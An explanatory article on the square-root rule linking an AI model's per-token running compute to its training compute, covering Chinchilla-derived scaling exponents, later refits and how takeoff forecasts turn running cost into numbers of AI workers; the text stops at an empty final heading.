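# How the Running Cost of an AI Model Scales with Its Training Compute: The Square-Root Rule in Takeoff Models

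## Training compute, running compute and tokens

Training a large language model takes a great deal of computation once, and each later use takes a little more. The square-root rule is the assumption that the computation a model needs for each piece of text grows with the square root of the computation used to train it. If one model took 100 times as much computation to train as another, it needs 10 times as much for each piece of text. The rule is based on a finding in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) about the best way to train a language model. Forecasters of an AI "takeoff", a rapid shift from AI that can do a small share of human work to AI that can do all of it, use the rule to estimate how many AI workers a stock of computer chips could support.

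### What a model does with a token

Language models process text as tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of longer words or punctuation marks. An English token averages about three quarters of a word. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) split 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, or 0.71 words per token.

Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. To generate text, the software around the model picks one of these tokens, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. A 500-word answer takes close to 700 such rounds. Processing the prompt is faster because all its tokens are available from the start. According to an article in ACM Queue, a computing magazine, the model processes the prompt's tokens in parallel, then produces its answer one token at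 a time, each from all the tokens before it. Both take about the same amount of arithmetic per token, but chips do the parallel kind more efficiently.

That arithmetic combines the tokens with the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that stores its parameters in large matrices. Most of the arithmetic is multiplying these matrices by lists of numbers that represent the tokens. One complete run from input to output is called a forward pass.

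This work is counted in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. (FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations per second.) For each token, a matrix multiplication uses each parameter once. The chip multiplies the parameter by a number derived from the token and adds the product to a running total, which takes two FLOP. A forward pass through all the matrices therefore takes about 2N FLOP per token, where N is the number of parameters. This holds for a dense model, which uses every parameter on every token. For a model that uses only some of its parameters on each token, N is the number of active parameters.

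The 2N figure leaves out part of the work of attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the ones before it. These comparisons involve no parameters, and the compute they take grows with the length of the text. According to *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online guide to training large models *How To Scale Your Model*, they take as much compute as everything else only once the number of tokens in the text is about eight times the model's width, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents one token. For a model with a width of 8,192, that is about 65,000 tokens, and at the 1,024 tokens that Kaplan and colleagues mostly used, the comparisons would add less than 2 percent. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) warns that for small models, leaving out the parameters that translate between tokens and numbers can also bias estimates.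 Takeoff forecasts concern large models, so long texts complicate them more than this bias does.

### Why training costs three times as much per token

During training, the model predicts each next token in a text, which takes a forward pass. The training software then compares the predictions with the actual tokens and runs a backward pass, which computes how a small change in each parameter would have changed the error. The software adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the error, then repeats the process on new text.

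The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass because each matrix now needs two multiplications where it needed one before. One of them yields the corrections to the matrix's own parameters. The other yields the error signal for the matrix's inputs, which the layer underneath needs in order to compute its own corrections. That makes 4 FLOP per parameter per token on top of the 2 from the forward pass, 6 in all. Training a dense model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes

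C ≈ 6ND

where C is the training compute, the total FLOP spent to produce the model.

Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, checked the two-to-one ratio by theory and by measurement and found that it can range from 1:1 to 3:1. The first layer of a network has a ratio of 1:1 because there is no earlier layer to pass error information back to. Training on very few examples at a time raises the ratio, because adjusting the parameters then takes up a larger share of the computation. Deep networks that process many examples at once, including large language models, have ratios close to 2:1. The measurements are only rough support, since Hobbhahn and Sevilla ran them on small networks and image classifiers with a counting tool that they had to correct by hand, but the theory is simple enough to need little more support.

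Hoffmann and colleagues tested their findings by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. In the notation below, 6e23 means a 6 followed by 23 zeros.

- Training: 6 × 7e10 × 1.4e12 ≈ 6e23 FLOP
- Running: 2 × 7e10 = 1.4e11 FLOP per token

The training budget that Hoffmann and colleagues report is 5.76e23 FLOP, within about 2 percent of the unrounded estimate.

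Dividing the cost of training by the cost per token gives 6ND / 2N, or 3D. The parameters cancel. Whatever the size of a dense model, the compute that trained it would also run it on three times as many tokens as it learned from, which for Chinchilla is 4.2 trillion. This is useful to forecasters because the chips are still there when training ends. If the training run had lasted 100 days, the same chips at the same efficiency could afterwards process nearly half a million tokens per second. (They would manage fewer in practice when writing, for the reason given above.)

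Training compute alone does not determine what a model costs to run. The table applies both approximations to four models whose sizes Hoffmann and colleagues list.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (6ND) | FLOP per token (2N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2e23 | 3.5e11 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0e23 | 5.6e11 |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6e23 | 1.1e12 |
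| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9e23 | 1.4e11 |

Gopher took about the same compute to train as Chinchilla but takes four times as much to run. GPT-3 took roughly half as much compute to train as Chinchilla but takes two and a half times as much to run. Despite needing more compute to run, both models scored lower than Chinchilla on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent, Gopher 60.0 and GPT-3 43.9. Estimating running compute from training compute therefore requires an assumption about how developers divide their training compute between a bigger model and more data.

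All four models are small by present standards. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5e26 FLOP, roughly 850 times as much as Chinchilla's. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that training compute for the leading language models had grown about fivefold per year since 2020.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula for how a model's performance changes with its size, its training data or its training compute. Researchers train many models, most of them small, fit a curve to the results and extend it to sizes that nobody has trained yet. The usual measure of performance is the loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that come next.

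Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss follows power laws, meaning that multiplying an input by a fixed factor multiplies the loss by another fixed factor. In their fits, doubling the number of parameters reduces the loss to about 95 percent of its former value, provided that data and training time are not the limit. Ten times as much compute, used efficiently, reduces it to about 89 percent. These gains are modest, but their regularity impressed people, since some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

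Because C ≈ 6ND, a developer with a fixed compute budget who makes the model larger must train it on fewer tokens. A model that is too large for the budget learns from too little text, while one that is too small can't make full use of the text it gets. The compute-optimal mix is between these extremes, where the loss is lowest for that budget. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models to find out how this mix changes as the budget grows, and the square-root rule follows from their results.

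Apart from Chinchilla and Gopher, the models in that study had at most about 16 billion parameters, so applying its fits to today's largest training runs is a long extrapolation. The fits also predict loss rather than the ability to do a job, so a forecast about work needs a further assumption that connects compute to the tasks a model can perform.

### Effective compute

As algorithms improve, developers need fewer FLOP to reach the same performance. Forecasters account for this with effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) gives an example in which one FLOP with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. A training run of 6e23 FLOP in 2025 would then count as 6e24 effective FLOP. AI Futures Project's 2025 forecast, the *AI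 Futures Model*, also states its requirements for advanced AI in effective compute.

Effective compute is a convenient single measure, but it can mislead when estimating running compute, so it helps to check whether a forecast uses effective or physical compute. Suppose a better training method makes a 70-billion-parameter model as good as one that would have taken ten times the compute under the old method. Effective training compute has risen tenfold, but the model still has 70 billion parameters and still needs 1.4e11 FLOP per token. Applying the square-root rule to effective compute would wrongly raise the estimate of running compute about threefold. Some takeoff models also assume that better software reduces the compute needed to run a model, which lowers the estimate.

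### What a takeoff model needs to know

A takeoff model is a set of equations for how quickly AI gets from one level of ability to a much higher one, usually accounting for AI speeding up its own development. Davidson measures takeoff as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. The median in his simulations was about three years, with a tenth of the runs under 0.8 years and a tenth over 12.5. The AI Futures Project asks how long AI takes to get from being able to replace a company's programmers to being far better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task.

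Running cost matters because AI needs compute as well as ability to replace workers. Davidson counts a task as one that AI could readily automate only if there is also enough runtime compute (the FLOP spent to run a finished model) for AI to replace everyone who does that task. The number of AI workers could be large, because a developer trains a model once and can then run many copies. Epoch AI observes that training a leading model commonly takes tens of thousands of graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work, while one running copy needs a few dozen. But chips in use for training cannot run copies at the same time, so *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of automation, divides a single stock of compute between training and what it calls "digital workers".

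At bottom the calculation is a division:

number of AI workers = runtime compute available ÷ runtime compute that one AI worker needs

An AI worker here means the runtime compute that does the work of one human worker. In the simplest version, this compute equals the FLOP per token multiplied by the tokens processed each second. Suppose, for illustration, that a worker must process 10 tokens per second. With a model of Chinchilla's size, each worker would need 1.4e12 FLOP/s, so chips that deliver 1.4e18 FLOP/s would support a million workers.

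Anyone who knows how many active parameters an existing AI model has can calculate its FLOP per token. Takeoff models cover AI models that nobody has built, so forecasters have a projected training compute but no parameter count. They must therefore assume how FLOP per token grows with training compute. They usually assume that it is proportional to C^a, where C is training compute and a is the cost exponent. The square-root rule sets a to 0.5.

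Small errors in the exponent a lead to large errors over the ranges that forecasts cover. Five more years of fivefold annual growth would multiply training compute by 3,125. Under the square-root rule, each token would then take 56 times as much computation as it does now. With an exponent of 0.4 it would take 25 times as much, and with 0.6, 125 times. If each AI worker kept using the same number of tokens, the same chips would support five times as many workers with an exponent of 0.4 as with 0.6. Since some of those workers would be doing AI research, an error in their number would also affect the projected speed of later progress.

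How much a fivefold error in running cost changes a forecast depends on how much compute is available when capable AI arrives. In Davidson's model, runtime compute seldom limits automation. His best guesses imply enough compute to run about 10 trillion copies of AGI by the time anyone trains it. He uses AGI to mean AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. A fifth of that number of copies would still far exceed the human population. But those guesses put the training requirement very high, at 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Davidson also notes that if training AGI takes less than about 1e28 FLOP, there may not be enough compute to run the copies needed to speed up research significantly. A fivefold error in running cost would matter a good deal more in that case.

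## How the square-root rule follows from the Chinchilla scaling law

A developer usually knows in advance how many chips it will have and for how long, and can train its largest model only once. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best model size for a fixed compute budget in three ways, training models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.

### Three estimates of the best model size

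One estimate came from training curves. The researchers trained models of up to about 10 billion parameters, with four runs at each size, the longest 16 times as long as the shortest. The loss falls during a run, so each run gives the loss that a model of that size reaches at many levels of compute. At each of 1,500 levels, they found the run with the lowest loss and recorded that model's size. Fitting a power law to those sizes gave N proportional to C^0.50.

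They also trained models of many sizes at each of nine fixed budgets, from 6e18 to 3e21 FLOP, giving the larger models fewer tokens. At each budget, loss falls and then rises as model size increases. They fitted a parabola to each of these curves and took its lowest point as the best size. The nine lowest points gave an exponent of 0.49.

Finally, they fitted a formula for the loss to the results of all the runs and solved it for the best model size, which gave an exponent of 0.46.

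With an exponent of 0.5, a developer that gets 100 times as much compute should train a model 10 times larger on 10 times as much text. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier found an exponent of 0.73, which would make the model 29 times larger and the text only 3.5 times longer. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the fixed-budget experiment on two other datasets and got 0.50 for web pages and 0.53 for code, so their result did not depend on one dataset.

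Chinchilla's better performance than Gopher is good evidence about the best model size at one budget. It is much weaker evidence about the exponent, which describes how the best size changes with budget, because the researchers had no comparable pair of large models at any other budget.

### Deriving the exponent

The formula splits the loss into three parts:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. A, B, α and β are positive constants that researchers estimate from the training runs. A larger α makes A/N^α shrink faster as the model grows, and a larger β makes B/D^β shrink faster as the amount of training data grows.

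The aim is to make L as small as possible while 6ND stays equal to the budget C. Since D = C/(6N), only one unknown is left:

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

As N grows, the size penalty falls and the data penalty rises. At the lowest point, the derivative with respect to N is zero:

−αA·N^(−α−1) + βB·(6/C)^β·N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying by N and rearranging gives a simple condition:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

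At this point, a slightly larger model would reduce the size penalty by exactly as much as the loss of training tokens would increase the data penalty. Replacing D with C/(6N) again and solving for N gives

N = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

The best model size is therefore proportional to C^(β/(α+β)), and the best number of tokens to C^(α/(α+β)). A dense model needs 2N FLOP per token, so its running cost is proportional to its size N, and the cost exponent a is also β/(α+β).

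Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.339 and β at 0.285, which gives an exponent of 0.285/0.624, or 0.46. This is close to 0.5 because α and β are nearly equal, and it would be exactly 0.5 if they were equal. The values of A and B don't affect the exponent. They only change the best model size by the same factor at every compute budget. For the exponent to be 0.6, β would have to be 1.5 times α, and for it to be 0.73, about 2.7 times.

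Nobody has proved that the two must be equal for real language models. But *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) cites two mathematical analyses of simplified learning problems in which the exponent is also 0.5.

### The rule in terms of tokens per parameter

For forecasting there is a simpler form, which replaces all the fitted constants with one number. Let τ be the number of training tokens per parameter, so that D = τN. Then C = 6ND = 6τN², and

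N = sqrt(C/(6τ))

FLOP per token = 2N = 2·sqrt(C/(6τ))

In the Chinchilla rule of thumb τ is about 20, and the running cost is then about 0.18 times the square root of C.

| Training compute (C) | Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | FLOP per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e24 | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.8e11 |
| 1e26 | 913 billion | 18 trillion | 1.8e12 |
| 1e28 | 9.1 trillion | 183 trillion | 1.8e13 |

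These figures agree well with the projections that Hoffmann and colleagues made from their training curves. The projected best budget is 1.27e26 FLOP for a model with 1 trillion parameters and 1.30e28 FLOP for one with 10 trillion. At those budgets, the formula gives 1.03 trillion and 10.4 trillion parameters.

The running cost follows the square root of C only while τ stays constant. If training compute rises 100-fold while developers raise τ from 20 to 80, the cost per token rises 5-fold instead of 10-fold. In general, if the best model size grows as C^a, the best τ grows as C^(1−2a), so τ is constant exactly when a = 0.5.

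An error in the level of τ matters less than an error in its trend. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) estimates the best ratio for Pythia, a family of open research models, at 60, with an uncertainty of plus or minus 38. Using 60 instead of 20 reduces the cost per token by a factor of 1.7 at every training budget, so the cost per token still grows with the square root of training compute.

### Why Kaplan and colleagues found 0.73

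Kaplan and colleagues studied smaller models, with at most 1.5 billion parameters. Their advice to put most new compute into model size influenced GPT-3 and several later models, and is partly why Gopher and MT-NLG had so many parameters and so little training text.

Hoffmann and colleagues thought the disagreement came from the learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for all their models, so a short run ended before the rate had come down.

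Porian and colleagues tested this explanation and several others in over 900 training runs. They copied the older set-up, then corrected one feature at a time and measured the exponent on two collections of web text.

| Set-up, each row adding one correction | Exponent on RefinedWeb | Exponent on OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 2020 set-up | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Count the output layer | 0.71 | 0.70 |
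| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fit the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and other settings to model size (constant learning rate) | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The copy started well above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had measured 0.88 and then lowered that to 0.73 to correct for batch size, the number of tokens a model processes between updates to its parameters.

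The output layer turns the model's final numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving this layer out of the count understates the compute by about 10 percent for the larger models in the experiment and by about 90 percent for the smallest. Small models therefore look smaller than they are, and the best model size seems to grow faster with compute than it does.

Warm-up is the start of training, when the learning rate climbs from near zero. In the 2020 set-up, it lasted for 1.6 billion tokens regardless of model size. For some small models, that was longer than the entire compute-optimal training run, so they needed extra tokens to finish warm-up. This inflated the optimal number of tokens at small compute budgets, so that number seemed to grow slowly as budgets rose, while the optimal model size seemed to grow quickly.

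The learning-rate schedule that Hoffmann and colleagues suspected turned out to matter little. The runs in the last row of the table used a constant learning rate and still reproduced the exponent Hoffmann and colleagues found. At Chinchilla's compute budget, the optimal model size predicted from these runs is within 15 percent of Chinchilla's actual size.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, used algebra to reach a similar conclusion about parameter counting. They removed the embedding parameters (those that translate between tokens and numbers) from the count in the Chinchilla formula, simulated training runs over the older study's range of sizes, and got an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. In very small models, nearly all the parameters are embeddings, and the total grows only as the cube root of the rest, which effectively replaces α with α/3 in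 β/(α+β). As models grow, embeddings become a negligible share and the exponent returns to its ordinary value. Pearce and Song also trained five models with 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters, and the same runs gave 0.49 or 0.74 depending on whether they counted embeddings. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026), which studies networks whose units communicate in discrete pulses, also finds the effect, with an exponent of 0.75 when parameters are counted the old way.

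The 0.73 figure came from errors that matter for small models and fade as models grow, so it is a poor guide to the large models in takeoff forecasts. Porian and colleagues tuned their settings on runs with 20 tokens per parameter, which could have biased the corrected figure towards that ratio, but they checked this and judged the effect to be small.

### Refits of the Chinchilla data

The 0.46 from the loss formula did not match the other two estimates well. At Gopher's compute budget, it implied a best model size of 40 billion parameters, trained on about 60 tokens per parameter, whereas Chinchilla was trained on 20. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) traced the discrepancy to a mistake in fitting the formula.

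The original team had not released its measurements, so Besiroglu and colleagues recovered them from a published chart. The position of each dot gave the model's size and training compute, and its colour gave the loss. They recovered 245 runs and excluded five with unusually high losses. Fitting the same formula to the other 240 gave α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, which imply an exponent of 0.513, with a standard error of about 0.02.

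The original fit was off because the fitting program averaged the errors over all the runs instead of summing them. The smaller numbers made it stop before it found the best fit, as the original team later confirmed. The same mistake led Hoffmann and colleagues to report an exponent between 0.454 and 0.455, a range so narrow that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs. At Chinchilla's budget, the corrected constants give a best size of 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, very close to the model the team had built.

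Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found another flaw in the original paper, whose parameter counts differ by up to 15 percent from those that a standard formula gives for the same models. This hardly affects the best ratio of tokens to parameters, which stays at about 20 under three ways of counting parameters and changes by only about one for each tenfold rise in compute.

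They then deliberately distorted the parameter counts to see what would break the result. Multiplying all the counts by the same factor changes the level of τ but leaves its trend flat. Adding or subtracting the same number of parameters for every model tilts the trend, because it changes small models proportionally more than large ones. Leaving out the embeddings is a similar mistake. When they shifted the counts by up to about 40 million parameters either way, α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. With β near 0.37, this corresponds to exponents from about 0.65 down to 0.43.

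*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fits the 245 runs with a small neural network instead of the standard formula, because the network can take almost any smooth shape. This gives an exponent of 0.482, compared with 0.513 from the formula.

These refits make the analysis more credible, but they are not independent measurements. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that the original results are still unreleased, so later work relies on the same 245 points from the chart. If the original training text or method biased the exponent, every refit would have the same bias.

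### Estimates from other developers

Other developers have run the experiment on their own data. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta describes fixed-budget experiments on models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, at budgets from 6e18 to 1e22 FLOP. The optimal number of training tokens grew as C^0.53, so the optimal model size grew as C^0.47. Meta extended the fit to its planned budget of 3.8e25 FLOP, nearly 4,000 times the largest test, and got an optimum of 402 billion parameters (it built a model with 405 billion) and 16.55 trillion tokens. That optimum has about 41 tokens per parameter, which puts the running cost about 30 percent below what the formula gives with τ = 20.

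*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists exponents from studies of many kinds of model. The listed exponents for DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, are 0.450 on an early version of its training text, 0.524 on a later version and 0.578 on OpenWebText2. The exponent for OLMo, a family of open models, is 0.458. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports 0.575 for its transformers, which means the best number of tokens per parameter falls as models grow.

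DeepSeek attributed its high figure to the quality of OpenWebText2, reasoning that better text favours larger models. Porian and colleagues got 0.52 on the same collection and suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the text, since the collection is small. Exponents vary more outside text. Czech and colleagues list 0.37 for images and 0.78 for one type of protein model, so the rule may not apply to systems that learn mostly from data other than text.

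Part of the scatter arises because the loss barely changes with model size near the bottom of each valley, so small measurement errors can move the apparent minimum a long way. At Chinchilla's budget, the corrected formula predicts a loss only a quarter of one percent higher for a model with half the best number of parameters and twice the tokens. Meta found that the valleys become even flatter as budgets rise, and took this as a sign that the exact size of its model did not matter much.

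Czech and colleagues recovered Meta's data points from a chart and fitted the loss formula to them directly. By this fit, the fixed-budget method had overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60 percent. Since training compute, 6ND, is fixed, the best model would have had about 640 billion parameters instead of 402 billion. The mistake wasted only 6.5 percent of the training compute, but it had a larger effect on running cost, because the larger model would have cost 60 percent more per token to run. The fitted α and β are also closer together than Meta's analysis implies, which puts the exponent at about 0.49. The two methods nearly agreed when Czech and colleagues removed the budgets at which the tested sizes were badly centred or the valley in the loss curve was too shallow.

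Extrapolation adds uncertainty that the standard errors do not include. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four sets of scaling experiments, including the Chinchilla and Llama 3 data, and looked for alternative constants that match each set at least as well as the usual fit. When these fits were extended to 300 times the largest training run, their predictions of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. These figures concern the loss, not the best model size, so they do not translate directly into an error in the exponent. But forecasts up to 1e28 FLOP go about a million times beyond Meta's largest test, and a close fit to small models is only limited evidence that the law holds that far out.

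### What the exponent does to running cost

Every row of the table starts from the same model, with C = 1e24, 20 tokens per parameter and 1.8e11 FLOP per token, and raises C 10,000-fold to 1e28. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI estimates, training compute rises that much in a little under six years.

| Cost exponent (a) | Rise in FLOP per token | FLOP per token at 1e28 | Best tokens per parameter at 1e28 |
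|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 (DeepSeek, early data) | 63-fold | 1.2e13 | 50 |
| 0.50 (square-root rule) | 100-fold | 1.8e13 | 20 |
| 0.578 (DeepSeek, OpenWebText2) | 205-fold | 3.7e13 | 4.8 |
| 0.73 (Kaplan and colleagues) | 832-fold | 1.5e14 | 0.3 |

Going back to an exponent of 0.73 would make each token more than eight times as expensive as under the square-root rule, and 13 times as expensive as with an exponent of 0.45. The model would also be trained on fewer tokens than it has parameters. Among the more recent estimates for text, the highest gives a running cost about three times the lowest. The standard error that Besiroglu and colleagues report accounts for only part of this gap. Their 80 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.49 to 0.54, which corresponds to a 90-fold to 140-fold rise in running cost.

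An exponent of 0.5 is a reasonable central value for compute-optimal text models. If the true exponent changes at large budgets, there is some reason to expect it to fall. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the best model size grew more slowly at the upper end of their range than a power law would predict, and warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for large models. Their formula cannot reproduce this slowdown because it always gives a power law.

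### The missing cost of use

The derivation minimises the loss for a given amount of training compute and has no term for the compute used to run the model after training. Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out that Chinchilla took less compute to run than Gopher, but this played no part in choosing its size.

The omission is harmless for a model that few people use. Running a model takes as much compute as training it once the model has processed three times its training tokens, and a widely used model may process far more than that. Its developer then has a reason to choose a smaller model, and loss rises only slightly when the model is somewhat smaller than optimal. In the corrected formula, a model half the optimal size for Chinchilla's training budget uses half as much compute per token. Its loss is one that a compute-optimal run could have reached with about 16 percent less training compute.

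Developers respond to this incentive. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they often train models meant for heavy use on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. According to Czech and colleagues, this is typical of small and medium-sized models, while developers still often train the largest model in a family close to the compute-optimal ratio. If all developers moved to a higher but constant ratio of tokens to parameters, running costs would fall by a fixed factor but still grow as the square root of training compute. The exponent falls only if the ratio keeps rising with training compute.

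## How takeoff models turn running cost into a number of AI workers

To count AI workers, a forecaster needs to know how much compute is available to run the model. The easiest source to estimate is the cluster of chips that trained it, because the training compute and the length of the training run determine the cluster's speed. Tom Davidson, with help from the researcher Lukas Finnveden, made a spreadsheet that calculates how many tasks this cluster could do at once if it stopped training and only ran the finished model.

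### Reusing the training cluster

Davidson starts from a budget in physical FLOP and assumes that training takes

C = 3hkmp²

Here p is the number of parameters (N in the earlier formulas). A forward pass takes k FLOP per parameter. Davidson sets k to 1.5 instead of the usual 2, following Bio Anchors, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates the compute needed to train transformative AI from comparisons with biological systems. The model trains on m tokens per parameter, with m set to 20, as in Chinchilla. The factor of 3 covers the forward and backward passes. With k = 2 and h = 1, the formula reduces to C = 6ND.

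The remaining factor, h, is the horizon length. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* takes the idea from Bio Anchors, where it means the average amount of data a model must process to show whether a small change has made it better or worse. When a model predicts the next token, the effect shows immediately, while a model learning to manage month-long projects might have to process a month of data first. A longer horizon increases the compute needed to train a model but not the compute needed to run it. The spreadsheet sets h to a modest 1.5.

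For a budget of 3e25 FLOP, the steps are:

- Parameters: sqrt(3e25 / (3 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 20)) = 4.71e11, or 471 billion
- Running cost: 1.5 × 4.71e11 = 7.07e11 FLOP per token
- Cluster speed: 3e25 FLOP over 1e7 seconds (about four months) = 3e18 FLOP/s
- Output: 3e18 / 7.07e11 = 4.24 million tokens per second
- Tasks in parallel, at 10 tokens per second each: 424,000

Ten tokens per second is about seven words per second, several times faster than people talk. Davidson calls the result a number of tasks. Treating each task as one human worker requires a further assumption about how much text a job needs.

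The spreadsheet repeats the calculation for larger budgets.

| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens per second | Tasks in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3e25 | 471 billion | 4.24 million | 424,000 |
| 3e27 | 4.7 trillion | 42.4 million | 4.24 million |
| 3e29 | 47 trillion | 424 million | 42.4 million |
| 3e33 | 4,700 trillion | 42.4 billion | 4.24 billion |

If training still takes four months, each 100-fold rise in training compute lets a developer run 10 times as many tasks, because the cluster has to be 100 times faster and each token takes 10 times as much compute. A developer that instead trained on the same chips for 100 times as long could run only a tenth as many tasks as before, because each token would take 10 times as much compute and the cluster would be no faster.

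### Two ways to count an AI

Davidson used the same formula in another spreadsheet for a training run of 1e29 FLOP, his best guess for the largest run by 2035, and got 346 million AIs. The settings that gave 424,000 tasks at 3e25 FLOP would give 24.5 million at 1e29 FLOP, about 14 times fewer.

Two choices account for all of the difference. The 2035 spreadsheet counts one forward pass per second as one AI, while the other allows 10 tokens per second for each task, so the 2035 spreadsheet gets 10 times as many AIs from the same compute. It also sets the horizon, h, to 3 instead of 1.5. Doubling h shrinks the model that a fixed budget can train by a factor of 1.41 (the square root of 2), so the cluster can run 1.41 times as many copies.

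Neither count measures how the AI's output compares with a person's. Assuming 10 tokens per second instead of 1 changes the count as much as a 100-fold change in training compute, so a reported number of AIs means little without the assumed speed.

### Why the number of parameters drops out

Without the horizon factor, the result depends on only three quantities. Because the parameters cancel, a cluster that trained a dense model on D tokens in T seconds can run it on 3D tokens in another T seconds. If each worker needs r tokens per second,

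number of workers = 3D / (T × r)

With no horizon factor, a budget of 3e25 FLOP trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. If running the model takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, the cluster could process 30 trillion tokens in the following four months. That is 3 million tokens per second, enough for 300,000 workers at 10 tokens per second. The total is 3D, where D is the number of training tokens. With a horizon factor h, it becomes 3D times h.

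Meta estimated that the optimum for Llama 3 was 16.55 trillion training tokens. If training on that many tokens took four months, the cluster could afterwards support just under 500,000 workers, each generating 10 tokens per second, which is similar to the earlier figure. All these counts are somewhat too high because they assume that chips generate text as efficiently as they train on it.

The square-root rule affects the result only through D. If the best amount of training data grows as the square root of C, so does the number of workers. More generally, if T and r stay the same, the number of workers grows as C^(1−a), because the compute for running models grows in proportion to C and the cost of each worker grows as C^a. The number would stop growing if a were 1 and would shrink if a were higher.

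### Running cost in the Full Takeoff Model

The Full Takeoff Model, which produced the forecasts in Davidson's 2023 report, takes running cost as a separate input that the square-root rule does not tie to training compute. He estimates that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 1e36 FLOP, and assumes that running one copy with those algorithms would take about 1.67e16 FLOP/s.

The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three production functions at the core of the model, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each turns capital, human labour and effective compute into output. Compute replaces labour on tasks that AI can perform. The number of AIs is proportional to the product of spending on running them, FLOP per dollar and software quality.

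AI automates a task fully only when it can produce more than the people who now do it. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives email as an example. If people write a billion emails a day, AI has to be able to write more than a billion a day of similar value. Automating one task can raise the threshold for another, because people who no longer write emails may move to coding, and AI then has more coders to replace.

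Davidson leaves price out when judging whether AI can perform a task, because he expects AI to be cheaper than people by the time it is capable enough. By a standard median estimate, the human brain performs 1e15 FLOP/s, and at the rental prices he quotes, that much computation costs about $10 an hour. His default for AGI is 17 times that, which would cost about $170 an hour on the same chips with 2020 algorithms. He expects compute to become much cheaper, but notes that heavy demand could raise chip prices and that the first AI to perform a task could be expensive to run.

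The default running cost of 1.67e16 FLOP/s is lower than the square-root rule predicts. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on 1e36 FLOP needs 1.8e17 FLOP per token, so the default would produce one token every 11 seconds. A long training horizon could explain the difference. In the spreadsheet formula, with one forward pass per second, the default training compute and running cost are consistent if the horizon h is 90.

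The next table shows how many AGIs a cluster could run after training one in four months. One column uses Davidson's default running cost for every training requirement. The other uses the square-root rule, assuming 20 training tokens per parameter and 10 tokens per second for each AGI.

| Compute needed to train AGI | AGIs at 1.67e16 FLOP/s each | AGIs under the square-root rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1e28 | 60,000 | 5.5 million |
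| 1e32 | 600 million | 550 million |
| 1e36 | 6 trillion | 55 billion |

With a fixed running cost, the number of AGIs rises in proportion to training compute, so the fixed cost gives far more AGIs than the rule at 1e36 and far fewer at 1e28. At 1e28, there would be 60,000 AGIs, about the same as the number of people who do software research for leading AI systems, which Davidson puts in the tens of thousands. This fits his warning that runtime compute could be scarce if AGI turns out to be easy to train. At his best guess of how hard AGI is to train, runtime compute is so plentiful that it typically takes under two years in the model to get from training AGI to being able to run 10 billion copies.

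### Software progress in the Full Takeoff Model

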